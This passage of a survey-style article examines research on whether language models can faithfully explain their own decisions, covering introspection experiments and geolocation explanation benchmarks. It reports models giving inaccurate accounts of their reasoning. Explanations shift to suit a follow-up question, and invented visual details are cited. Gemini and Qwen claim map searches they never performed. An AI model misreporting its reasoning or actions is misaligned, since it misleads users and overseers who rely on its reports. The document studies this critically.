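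In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to make a choice for a character but to state only how heavily it had weighted each attribute. The model could not see its earlier choices. The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, which had not learned these preferences, answered the same questions with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01.

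An invented example shows how accurate a report with a correlation of 0.54 is:

| Attribute of the condo | Weight in the model's choices | Weight the model reports |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 80 | 40 |
| Ceiling height | −50 | 40 |
| Natural light | 60 | 20 |
| Distance to a station | −80 | −50 |
| Age of the building | −10 | −50 |

Both columns average zero, so the correlation is the sum of the row products divided by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together:

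r = 6,900 / √(19,000 × 8,600) = 0.54

The report has the right sign for every attribute except ceiling height, so a reader who trusted it would predict the wrong choice between two condos that differed only in ceiling height. It also overstates the weight given to the building's age. The published figures pool the weights of all the characters, and the reports may have been much more accurate for some characters than for others.

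The models also chose for 100 new characters whose preferences they had not learned. Their reports correlated with the weights in their choices nearly as strongly, at 0.46 and 0.40. But this is much weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model that chooses as most people would can describe its choices fairly well by saying what most people want.

### Rules for classifying text

An earlier study, *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024), asked models to state the simple rules that determined whether five-word strings were labelled true or false. One rule was that the string contains the word "lizard". Each model received labelled examples, classified new strings, and then had to write down the rule. Of the rules that each model applied best, GPT-4 stated 72% correctly and GPT-3 stated 7%. Anyone could have worked out the rules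 from the examples in the prompt, so GPT-4's success is no evidence that it had access to its own classification process.

Sherburn and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 until it followed ten of the rules with over 90% accuracy. To check that it had learned the intended rules, they included strings designed to catch near misses, such as "parisian" where the rule required "paris". The fine-tuned model stated no rule correctly in 200 attempts, although its prompt still contained examples. When given two candidate rules to choose between, it beat chance for only about half of the ten. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and had no training in following instructions, which may explain part of the failure.

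GPT-4o succeeded where GPT-3 had failed, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) found that model size and the amount of training both matter. The researchers repeated the experiment with random preference weights on open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Models of all sizes learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between learned and intended weights. Only the largest model showed signs of learning to report its new preferences. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their own choices, which the researchers can't fully explain.

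They then trained the largest model again with slightly different settings and saved versions of it along the way. In an early version, the learned weights had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights but only about 0.25 with the model's reports. In a later version, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had therefore followed the rule well for some time before it could describe it, and nobody had trained it to report anything. Google's Gemma-4 models did not show this delay. In the larger one, either accurate choices and accurate reports developed together or the reports stayed poor.

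### What else could produce a correct report

A model could describe its decision rule correctly for any of four reasons:

- It uses common sense about what people in general would weigh.
- It reads its own earlier answers and infers the rule from them, as an observer would.
- It has a stored fact about itself. Training on the choices may also have taught it to state matching weights, without any link between the statement and the process that makes the choices.
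- It has access to the process, so that its report depends on the internal state that produces the choice.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, examine how well existing experiments separate such explanations. They set two conditions for introspection. The model's report must require privileged access, meaning that nobody could produce it from the input alone. It must also come from what they call second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess". The table applies their reasoning to the main experimental designs.

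| What the model has to do | What the design excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| State a rule after reading labelled examples | Very little | Inferring the rule from the examples |
| Predict labels that researchers computed from its internal vectors | Less than it seems to | Predicting the labels from the text |
| Report random weights learned in training | Common sense and reading its own choices | A stored fact about itself |
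| Predict its own behaviour better than another model can | Anything the other model could learn from the same examples | Silently doing the task and using the result |
| Report a concept that researchers added to its vectors | Clues in the text and stored facts | A general reaction to something irregular |

A model may be able to predict labels computed from its internal vectors without having privileged access to those vectors. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal vectors, showed the model some labelled sentences, and asked it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that received only the word vectors entering the first layer, before the model had processed the words in context. These classifiers did at least as well as the models. When the labels came from an arbitrary direction in the vectors, unrelated to the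 meaning of the sentences, a model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have got by always giving the more common label.

The second condition is stricter than the study of cues requires. Singh and colleagues point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeded a certain length. Such a program would be reliable without monitoring itself in any interesting sense. But someone who wants to know whether red soil changed a model's guess needs only a report that reliably depends on the soil's effect, whether or not the model represents that effect to itself.

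### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model has privileged access to its own behaviour by comparing it with a second model given the same evidence. They fine-tuned the first model on correct answers to questions about what it would do, such as what the second character of its answer would be if someone asked it to complete a certain sentence. They then fine-tuned the second model on the same information about the first. If self-prediction relied only on patterns in the training examples, the second model should have predicted the first model's behaviour about as well as the first model did.

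Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly in 48.5% of cases, while GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama's behaviour, was correct in 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly in 49.4% of cases, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's in 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage can't have come from one model being more capable. More training examples did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

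A further experiment is evidence against the idea that the model predicts itself from memorised facts. The researchers took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it no new examples of self-prediction, so any facts it had memorised about itself were now out of date. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and the old behaviour in 21.7%.

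*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects to this type of comparison. Models with different training data may differ in what they can easily learn to predict, and a model could beat an outsider simply because the outsider is built differently. A better outsider would be nearly identical to the model. Atkinson and colleagues report that, in that paper's tests on judgements about language, similarity between models accounted for most of the apparent advantage of self-report.

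Even if the advantage is real, it may reveal little about whether a model can report the reasons for its answers. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. Asked for the second character of its answer to "Near the summits of Mount", it could work out internally that it would say "Fuji" and then take the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, since they could not produce the whole output within one forward pass. But a model could predict its answer this way without identifying the cue that led to it.

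One of the negative results is closer to the question of cues. The researchers trained models to predict whether they would change an answer under pressure, for instance when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own reaction correctly in 74.5% of cases, well above the 50% expected from a constant guess. GPT-4o, trained on the same information, predicted Llama's reaction correctly in 76.5%. Llama's accuracy does not meet Nisbett and Wilson's standard for self-knowledge, because an outside model predicted its reactions at least as well. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may do better.

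### Whether deciding and reporting use the same parts of the network

The experiment with random weights leaves open whether a model's choices and its reports have the same cause. To find out, Atkinson and colleagues looked inside the network. They had trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, so the preferences had to be there. If the report depends on the same preferences as the choice, the same parts of the adapter should matter for both.

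The direct way to find the parts that matter is to switch each one off and see how the output changes, which takes a long time when there are many parts. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It multiplies what a part adds to the computation by the rate at which the output would change if that addition changed very slightly. A rate measured at one setting can be misleading, because the network doesn't respond in a straight line, so the researchers turned the whole adapter up gradually and averaged over seven settings:

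a(s) = (1/7) × Σ [ δ(s) × ∂L/∂δ(s) ]

δ(s) is what part s of the adapter adds, and L is the distance between the model's current output probabilities and those it gives with the adapter fully on. A part gets a large score if turning it up does a lot to bring the output to its final form. The researchers scored every part twice, once while the model made choices and once while it reported weights. They compared the two lists of scores by their cosine similarity:

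similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √( Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ² )

Suppose an adapter had only three parts, and they scored 3, 1 and 0 for choosing. If they scored 3, 0 and 1 for reporting, the similarity between the two sets of scores would be 0.9. If they scored 0, 1 and 3 for reporting, it would be 0.1.

The researchers wanted models that chose equally well but differed in their reports, so they started from the early and late versions of their 32-billion-parameter model. They added a second, smaller adapter to each and trained it on one new character. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the late version reported its weights accurately. The average similarity between choosing and reporting was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others.

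In the accurate reporters, the parts that mattered most for both choosing and reporting were in layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate ones, layer 38 mattered most for reporting, but layer 49 mattered most for choosing. The researchers suspect that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference early enough in the network for its existing language abilities to use it. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in the 14-billion-parameter model, which had not learned to report accurately. Its reports became markedly more accurate. This fits with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that a model can use information that is not in the J-space, the part of its activity that is ready to be put into words.

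Attribution scores are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues checked them by intervention. They switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect returned on the other task. The inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

However, all the accurate reporters were built on the late version and all the inaccurate ones on the early version, so something else that changed with further training could explain the difference in similarity. The researchers also examined the early version alone, which reported some characters' preferences more accurately than others. Accuracy rose with similarity there too, but the correlation was only 0.20 and barely distinguishable from zero.

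The scores of the two groups also overlap, so the method can't classify an individual model with confidence. The researchers treat high similarity as good evidence that a report is accurate, but low similarity as only weak evidence that it isn't. They mention that a model with accurate reports but low similarity could be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right weights through a process unconnected with its choices. Their setting is also very simple, with five numerical attributes that add up to a score, and nobody knows whether the result extends to decisions without such a simple rule.

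If the shared route is real, the model's report is less likely to come from a separately stored fact, but that doesn't mean the model observes itself deciding. The choice and the report could both draw on one stored set of preferences. That would be enough to make a report of a general rule true for the right reason, but not a report about a particular case. For example, a model might correctly report that it usually gives soil a lot of weight when guessing a photograph's location, and still be wrong about a photograph in which a piece of the camera car determined its guess.

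### Injected concepts

To test reports about a particular moment, researchers can change the model's internal vectors while it is running and ask whether it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude models. Lindsey, who also led the study of how Claude adds 36 and 59, first recorded the model's activity on a text that contained a concept and subtracted its activity on a comparable text without it. Adding a multiple of the difference to the residual stream injects the concept:

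h(new) = h + α · v

v is the vector for the concept and α is the strength of the injection. The prompt explained that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked the model whether it detected one and what it was about. When Lindsey injected a vector derived from text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed an injected thought, which seemed related to loudness or shouting.

At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time and almost never claimed to detect one when there was none. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that the rest of what a model says about its experience may be embellishment.

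Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria. It must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different report. The influence must be internal, so the model can't just infer its state from what it has already written. The model must also have registered something about its state before reporting it, instead of just outputting the injected word. Lindsey says he has only indirect evidence for this last criterion. An injection that pushes a model towards the word "bread" isn't enough to make it answer "yes", so the yes-or-no question requires some further step.

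In another experiment, he put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. But if he injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before that point in the conversation, it accepted the word as intended. So the model's explanation of its output depended at least partly on its earlier internal states. The experiment also shows that this explanation can be wrong when those states are misleading.

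### Detecting an injection without knowing its content

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. In trials with coherent replies, Qwen3-235B detected an injection up to 53.9% of the time, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B detected an injection at most 31.7% of the time and named the right concept at most 12.9% of the time. Neither model claimed to detect anything in the few dozen trials without an injection.

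Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The other wrong guesses also tended towards concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. A model with partial access to the concept might have guessed something related, such as "toast" for bread. The researchers conclude that the models can tell that something is unusual but not what it is.

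Two further experiments separated detecting an injected concept from naming it. In one, the researchers placed the injected word in the conversation beforehand, as if the model had said it. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen but detection by no more than 11.4. In the other, they stopped the injection before the model began to reply, and the model named the concept far less often. An injected concept makes a model more likely to say the corresponding word, which could explain many of the correct answers even if the model had no insight into the injection.

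Even detecting an injected thought depends on the setting. At many layers, the injection made Qwen about as likely to say that another model had received a thought as that it had received one itself. At a layer without this problem, a strong injection still led Qwen to claim in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It said yes more often when asked about injected thoughts, so Lederman and Mahowald think that some of the detection is real.

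Singh and colleagues tested what the models detect by adding trials in which they left the model's vectors unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had seemed able to detect injections, often reported injections in these trials too. When the researchers offered "manipulated by the text" as a separate answer, the models still could not tell text manipulation from injection. Their original success may therefore have come from a general sensitivity to anything odd.

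Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that noticing an oddity still counts as introspection under Lindsey's criteria if the oddity is inside the model and the report depends on it. Their three models had to say which of ten words carried an injection, or that none did. The models found the right word in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the words. A small group of attention heads, the units that make up an attention step, influenced whether a model reported an injection, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it gave.

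However, finding the position may not require much insight. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) set a similar task with nine sentences and trained a probe to find the altered one. Early in a model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time while the model was still guessing. The probe did better than chance even on networks with random weights. An injection evidently leaves an easily detected trace, so a model that learns to report it may be unable to report anything else about its computation.

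Some models don't report changes to their internal states at all. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal vectors of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked the models whether anything had changed. Their answers scored 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In two of the models, a probe detected the alteration with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, so information about it was present but did not reach their answers.

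These results conflict less than they seem to, because success depends heavily on which layer is altered and how the model was trained. When Rubin and colleagues altered a model's first layer, it answered correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 37.7% when they altered a slightly later one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study that fine-tuned models to detect injections. Those models reached 95.5% detection and 71.2% correct naming on concepts that were not in the training. Language models can therefore learn to name injected concepts better, although most have had no such training.

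### Why noticing a disturbance is not naming a cue

An injection artificially makes the model's internal state unusual, which a cue in a photograph normally does not do. When red soil makes a model favour Kenya, the network is working as it does on millions of other inputs, so there is no irregularity to detect. A model could therefore be excellent at detecting injections and still fail to detect that soil had affected its guess.

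A useful report about a cue also has to name the cue and describe its effect. The tested models are worst at naming the cue. Even when a model correctly names an injected concept, it reports only that the concept was present. Someone who asks why the model chose Kenya wants to know whether the answer would have been different without the soil, and none of the injection experiments required models to report that.

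The experiment with random weights comes closer to testing whether a model can describe its decision rule, since a weight is how much an attribute affects a choice. But the researchers listed five attributes and asked the model to give a number for each. With a photograph, the model has no such list and has to find the relevant details among hundreds before it can describe how much each one affected its choice.

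### A correct choice with explanations that don't agree

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) report a small experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no such list. It appears in an appendix to *BELLS-O*, a paper mainly about software that filters harmful requests to AI systems. The researchers asked the model to summarise a dangerous topic, such as atomic weapons, and then to write an unrelated, harmless story about a boy riding his bicycle in Austria. In a new conversation, the model wrote the same kind of story without first writing a summary. A fresh copy of the model then saw only the two stories and had to say which seemed more threatening, answering just "1" or "2".

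In all ten scenarios tested, the model picked the story written after the dangerous topic, whichever order the stories came in. When the first topic was bananas, it chose at random. The stories therefore seem to have carried some trace of the earlier topic, though a reader would hardly find either story threatening. In the published example, the boy rides through Graz to a bakery in one story and through an alpine meadow in the other.

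When the researchers asked the model to explain its choice, it cited phrases that supposedly revealed a hidden tension. The researchers judged that none of them distinguished the stories, since all would fit an ordinary tale about cycling. This judgment rests on their reading of the texts, as they did not test whether editing the phrases changed the model's choice.

A second experiment does not depend on that reading. The model again compared two stories, this time to say which one was being used to evaluate it. The researchers then continued the conversation from its answer in seven separate branches, each with a different follow-up question. The seven explanations should have been similar if the model were recalling a stable reason, but they varied with the questions. The model cited literary polish and heavy-handed symbolism when the researchers accepted its choice, but reinterpreted the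 same structure and argued for the other story when they disputed it. Each explanation was confident and made sense on its own.

Waibl and colleagues finally showed the model all seven explanations and asked which was the most honest account of its reasoning. It chose the one that admitted uncertainty about the cue. This answer may not reflect insight into its own reasoning, because anyone who had read seven conflicting explanations of one choice would probably have picked the same one.

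## How models' explanations of photo locations compare with those of experts

Claude's explanations of its choices about the stories of cycling in Austria could not be compared with those of experts, because nobody is an expert at sensing danger in such stories. Explanations of photo locations are easier to assess, because the best human players of location-guessing games can list the evidence for their guesses. The error in a guess can be measured as a distance, and anyone can check whether a stated cue is in the picture. A model usually has to combine several cues, because one rarely settles the answer.

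In the game GeoGuessr, players see a Google Street View scene and mark its location on a map. Researchers and players have inferred how the score falls with distance:

score = 5000 × exp( −10d / D )

Here d is the error in kilometres and D is about 14,917 km for the world map. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to compare 23 models with finalists of the game's world championship. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points over 42 rounds, equivalent to an error of 207 km. The better of the two finalists' guesses in each round averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to 70 km. The finalists had one minute and a map, while the models had up to 40 steps to look around but no map.

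Opus 4.8 did even better, with 4,646 points, when it could turn the camera but not move along the road. It typically looked at less than a third of the sphere around the camera, so it needed only some of the available cues. The models also had to briefly justify their answers, but Mao and colleagues scored only the answers.

### o3's reasons beside its guesses

After o3 identified the beach in Piper's photo, Scott Alexander tested it on harder pictures using Piper's long prompt. He describes the results in Astral Codex Ten. One picture was a Street View image of a featureless plain on the border of Texas and New Mexico. o3 named the Llano Estacado, a region of roughly 300 by 100 miles that includes the spot. When Alexander asked for a more exact location, its answer was about 110 miles off.

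Alexander summarises o3's reasons as the type of grass, the colour of the sky and the scarcity of truly flat plains. He found this explanation unsatisfying because o3 seemed to settle on the region too quickly. The stated cues seem too general for such a specific guess. Either o3 used finer details of the grass and sky that it didn't describe, or something else contributed.

Alexander then chose a picture with no vegetation or sky, which showed the flag of an imaginary country planted among rocks near Gorak Shep in Nepal. o3 correctly guessed a spot just north-east of Gorak Shep, give or take 8 km. But it failed on a close-up of a lawn in Michigan, guessing the Pacific Northwest, then England, then Wisconsin. Shown the whole house, it chose a suburb in Minnesota. When Alexander told it the answer, it replied that it should have known. He looked up the street it had guessed and found it uncannily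 like his old neighbourhood, so the mistake was reasonable and it is doubtful that o3 should have known the answer.

The most informative case is a brown rectangle cut from Alexander's photograph of the Mekong in Thailand. o3 guessed the Ganges and ranked the Mekong fourth. It explained that upstream dams now trap the Mekong's silt, turning the lower river from brown to blue-green. The photograph was from 2008, and when Alexander gave o3 that date in a new conversation, it ranked the Mekong first, though it picked a stretch over a thousand miles from the correct one.

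If o3 had ranked the Mekong lower because of its recent change of colour, the date should have moved the river up the list, and it did. This is some evidence that the stated reason affected the ranking. But Alexander ran each version only once, and o3 might have ranked the rivers differently on a second attempt even without the date.

A false location in the image file did not mislead o3 in another informal test. Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* describes five rounds that o3 narrowly won against Sam Patterson, a strong player. Patterson also added false coordinates to the files and reminded o3 to read them. o3 reported that the coordinates pointed to Bangkok but rejected them because the scene looked like a coffee-growing region of the Andes. Since o3 didn't follow the coordinates, the test doesn't show whether it would have disclosed relying on them.

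### How GeoRC scores an explanation

A few examples can't show how often a model's reasons are good, so Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) collected 800 explanations for *GeoRC*, which they call reasoning chains, from three expert players for 500 Street View scenes. The players were Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion, and Joshua Diao and Tejas Santanam, who rank in the top 0.01%. All three explained the same 150 scenes and divided the other 350 among themselves. They also co-wrote the paper.

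The experts were told to follow their actual thought process and to describe features in a way others could check. For example, an expert should describe a short bollard with a reflector and a black cap, and say where such bollards occur, instead of calling it "an Austria bollard". The experts most often cited infrastructure, such as poles and bollards, followed by vegetation and architecture. They also used clues specific to the game, such as the camera car and image quality.

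To score a model's chain, a judge rates from 0 to 100 how well the expert's chain supports each of the model's points. The average is the precision. The judge then rates how well the model's chain supports each of the expert's points, and that average is the recall. The final score, F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model gives three reasons for placing a photograph in Kenya, and an expert gives four. The points and ratings here are invented.

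| Chain | Point | Support in the other chain |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The soil is red, as in much of East Africa | 90 |
| Model | Traffic keeps left | 100 |
| Model | The sky is partly cloudy | 0 |
| Expert | Dark red soil is common in Kenya and Uganda | 90 |
| Expert | Cars drive on the left | 100 |
| Expert | Part of the camera car is visible | 0 |
| Expert | Round wooden poles carry the power lines | 0 |

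The precision is 190 / 3 = 63.3 and the recall is 190 / 4 = 47.5, so F1 is 54.3. Every point counts equally, so the model got a fairly high score even if the camera car, which it left out, was the decisive cue for telling Kenya from Uganda.

In *Geolocation*, a Georgia Tech lecture, James Hays, another of GeoRC's co-authors, works through a real reasoning chain about a road in Malaysia. Gemini 3 made seven points, which scored between 0.60 and 0.95 against Diao's five, on a scale from 0 to 1. Precision was 0.785, recall 0.68 and F1 0.73. Even a point about a concrete drainage ditch scored at least 0.60, though Diao hadn't mentioned a ditch. Gemini didn't mention the road's double white centre lines and solid outer lines, a combination that Diao said is found only in Malaysia within the region.

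For the full benchmark, the judge was Qwen3-4B, a small language model that was given both chains but not the photograph. On 225 pairs of chains, its scores correlated with those of human graders at about 0.69 and differed from them by about 12 points on average, so its score for a single chain is unreliable. Averages over 800 chains are steadier, with margins of about 1.5 points. But the 225 pairs included expert chains, model chains and chains written without the image, so some of the correlation may come from telling these groups apart. The judge could be less accurate at ranking two similar models.

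Talreja and colleagues also tried a judge that also received the photograph, hoping to catch invented details. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.50 with those of the human graders, so they used the text-only judge. That judge can give credit for an invented bollard if the expert mentioned a similar one.

### Accurate guesses with weaker explanations

The table gives the main results. Each F1 value is the average of the F1 scores of individual chains, so it differs slightly from an F1 score calculated from the precision and recall columns.

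| Who wrote the chain | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, compared with one another | 55.1 | 65.4 | 56.7 | 90.0–97.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 | 43.7 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 44.1 | 43.4 | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.2 | 44.3 | 42.8 | 88.0% |
| GPT-5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 42.3 | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.2 | 38.2 | 40.2 | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.0 | 48.3 | 29.1 | 69.4% |
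| Gemma-3-12B | 23.6 | 35.6 | 25.2 | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 22.3 | 36.9 | 24.0 | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.8 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 64.4% |
| Text model told the location, with no image | 27.9 | 20.1 | 18.1 | – |

Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country about as often as the least accurate of the three experts, but its explanations matched the experts' less closely than the experts' matched one another, by 13 points. GPT-5 was right much more often than GPT-4.1, but its explanations matched the experts' about as closely as GPT-4.1's did.

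The models' explanations differ from the experts' mainly in what they leave out. Gemini 3 Pro's precision of 52.2 is close to the experts' 55.1, but its recall is 27 points lower. It also scored lower overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro, because its recall fell by more than its precision rose. It may have made fewer points than the older model.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the models. Experts sometimes used the game's compass, which the models didn't have. All the models received the same prompt, though some might have done better with a different one. The open models were also small, because the researchers lacked the computing power for larger ones.

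GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the newest models in these results, date from 2025. Mao and colleagues tested many models from 2026 but scored only their answers. Hays says in the lecture that the gap in explanation has hardly narrowed over the last few generations of models, which fits the table but may not hold for the latest models.

### A chain written without the photograph

The last row of the table matters most for interpreting the others. Talreja and colleagues gave a text model the country and city, but not the picture, and asked it to write a chain. It could only describe what such a place usually looks like, yet its chains scored 18.1. Chains that experts had written about a different, randomly chosen location scored 1.9.

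This baseline resembles the outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, who guessed what had influenced people's ratings without seeing the file. Someone who knows that a photograph comes from rural Ukraine can mention concrete poles and white houses and will often be right. Knowing the photograph's location is therefore enough to reach agreement of about 18. The four open models scored only 4 to 11 points above the baseline, while GPT-4.1 scored about 26 points above it, two thirds of the way from the baseline to the experts.

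The small models may have taken more information from the photographs than these differences suggest. They named the wrong country in 31% to 42% of cases, whereas the text model always had the right one. A model that mistakes Uruguay for Portugal will probably look for Portuguese features. A fairer comparison would use only the photographs for which a model named the right country.

The baseline also doesn't show whether GPT-4.1's reasons produced its guess. Its writer can't see the photograph, so beating it shows only that GPT-4.1's explanation uses the photograph. To learn more, researchers would need a second model that sees the photograph, is told GPT-4.1's answer and writes reasons for it. If the second model's chains agreed with the experts' as well as GPT-4.1's do, GPT-4.1's score would be no evidence that it could report how it had reached its answer.

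### Invented, misplaced and missing evidence

Talreja and colleagues also read the low-scoring chains and describe several recurring errors, the most serious of which is inventing details. Their conference abstract mentions invented writing and infrastructure. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified buildings in an Indian photograph as a particular sugar factory in Nag Hammadi, Egypt. Larger open models make such errors too. In an example from *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026), Qwen3-VL-235B placed a Sri Lankan waterfront in Toronto because of a "distinctive red-lit tower" that wasn't in the picture.

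Researchers can learn more about faithfulness from an invented detail than from a low score. If the tower isn't in the photograph, it can't be a visual cue that led the model to Toronto. But the model may have mistaken other lights for a red tower and relied on that. Its explanation would then misdescribe the photograph but accurately report what the model relied on. If the model instead settled on Toronto first and then added a tower to support that answer, the explanation would not reflect how it chose the city.

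Hays favours the second explanation. In an article from Georgia Tech, he asks why the features that models invent are so often consistent with the correct guess. He believes that models recognise a place implicitly, for many reasons, and then look for evidence to support it. If the invented features were misperceptions unconnected with the answer, they should often point to the wrong country, so the pattern he describes would support his view. But he does not count how often it occurs, and a model's expectations about a place could also distort how it perceives the photo before it chooses an answer.

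Models also connect real features with the wrong country. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a white roadside post with an orange reflector as the standard German design, but the photograph was taken in Czechia. Diao described the same post as having two orange stripes on a black band, a design found in Czechia and Slovakia, and then used the road lines to choose between the two countries. Experts tend to consider several countries and narrow them down, whereas the models often assigned a feature to one country immediately.

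GeoRC's human graders did not penalise this error directly. Under their guidelines, they had to compare the features and ignore whether the chain linked them to the right region. For example, if one chain linked white outer road lines to Africa and the other linked them to the Middle East, the two points still counted as agreeing. A chain can therefore score well even if it misinforms readers about where features are found.

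Some explanations cite checks that never happened, since the models had no access to maps or any other tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to have read part of a Ukrainian town's name in blurry letters on a bus stop and to have confirmed the exact location with a Google Maps search. It named the right country, so a reader who checked only the country would have had no reason to doubt the search. Qwen3-VL-8B similarly claimed to have examined Google Earth.

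Other points are true but useless, such as Llama-3.2's remark that a blue sky with white clouds fits the climate of Victoria, Australia. Such remarks lower precision because experts rarely make them. They may also explain why Qwen2.5-VL-7B's recall was twice its precision, since it listed so many points that some matched the experts'.

The models often missed small details that the experts noticed, such as yellow and black stripes on the ends of a bridge in Panama, or distant snow poles in Norway. For a photograph of South Africa, all three experts mentioned wooden poles with clusters of small insulators. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named South Africa but didn't mention the poles. GPT-5 placed the photograph in rural Australia and cited wooden poles as a match.

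Talreja and colleagues suspect that models lose small details when they encode the image. This would explain GPT-5's mistake, but not Gemini's correct answer. Gemini's explanation omits the poles that the experts noticed, so we can't tell whether the model used them or recognised South Africa from something else.

In one test, the researchers shrank a photograph from 2,880 by 1,546 pixels to 256 by 256. Gemma 3's guess changed from North Dakota to Kharkiv in Ukraine, but it cited overhead power lines both times. It described them as common in rural North America the first time and as a significant clue the second. The mere presence of power lines can't have decided between the two places, though the model may have seen them differently at the lower resolution. The model also chose its words partly at random, so its guess might have changed even if the picture had stayed the same.

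Models explain a photo's location much better when the evidence is already in words. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both read the names Bad Ragaz and Landquart on a Swiss road sign and correctly explained where those towns are. Repeating a place name is easier than describing the arrangement of insulators on a pole.

### Relating reasons to answers in EarthWhere

GeoRC measures a model's accuracy and its explanations separately. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to connect the two in *Where on Earth?* with a benchmark called EarthWhere. For 310 of its 810 images, they took clues from videos in which people work out a location step by step. Seven doctoral students checked the clues, leaving 861 that are visible in the images.

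A judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decides whether a model's reasoning uses each clue to narrow down the location or support the conclusion. The simple thinking score is the fraction of clues used. Since some clues are worth more than others, Qian and colleagues also weight them by their Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit:

wᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

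K is the number of clues, S is any group of them that leaves out clue i, and v(S) is the judge's estimate of how good an answer someone could give from the clues in S alone. The weight wᵢ is the average increase in v from adding clue i, taken over every order in which the clues could be added.

Suppose a photo has two clues, a shop sign and red soil. In this invented example, the judge gives the best answer possible from the sign alone 0.8, from the soil alone 0.2, and from both 0.9. The sign adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its weight is the average, 0.75. The soil adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its weight is 0.15. A model that mentions only the sign gets 0.75, compared with 0.5 under the simple score.

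Qian and colleagues then correlated these scores with the quality of the models' answers, treating a higher correlation as a sign of more faithful reasoning. The correlations ranged from 0.12 for GPT-5 with web search to 0.39 for GPT-4o without it, so the clues a model mentioned accounted for at most about 15% of the variation in the quality of its answers. GPT-5 shows only a summary of its reasoning, which may be why its correlations were the lowest.

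Even a high correlation would not show that the explanations are faithful, because familiarity with a place could improve both the answer and the list of clues. A model familiar with Paris will tend to name the city and describe its typical features, whether or not it used those features to recognise the city. The models' answer scores averaged 47 percentage points higher on images from YouTube, mostly of Europe and America, than on images from the Chinese site Bilibili, and their thinking scores were 0.24 higher.

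The weights are limited in a similar way because they reflect the judge's estimate of how much a clue should help, not how much it helped the model under test. A model that recognised a street from the colour of its paving and honestly reported this would get no credit unless the paving was on the human list.

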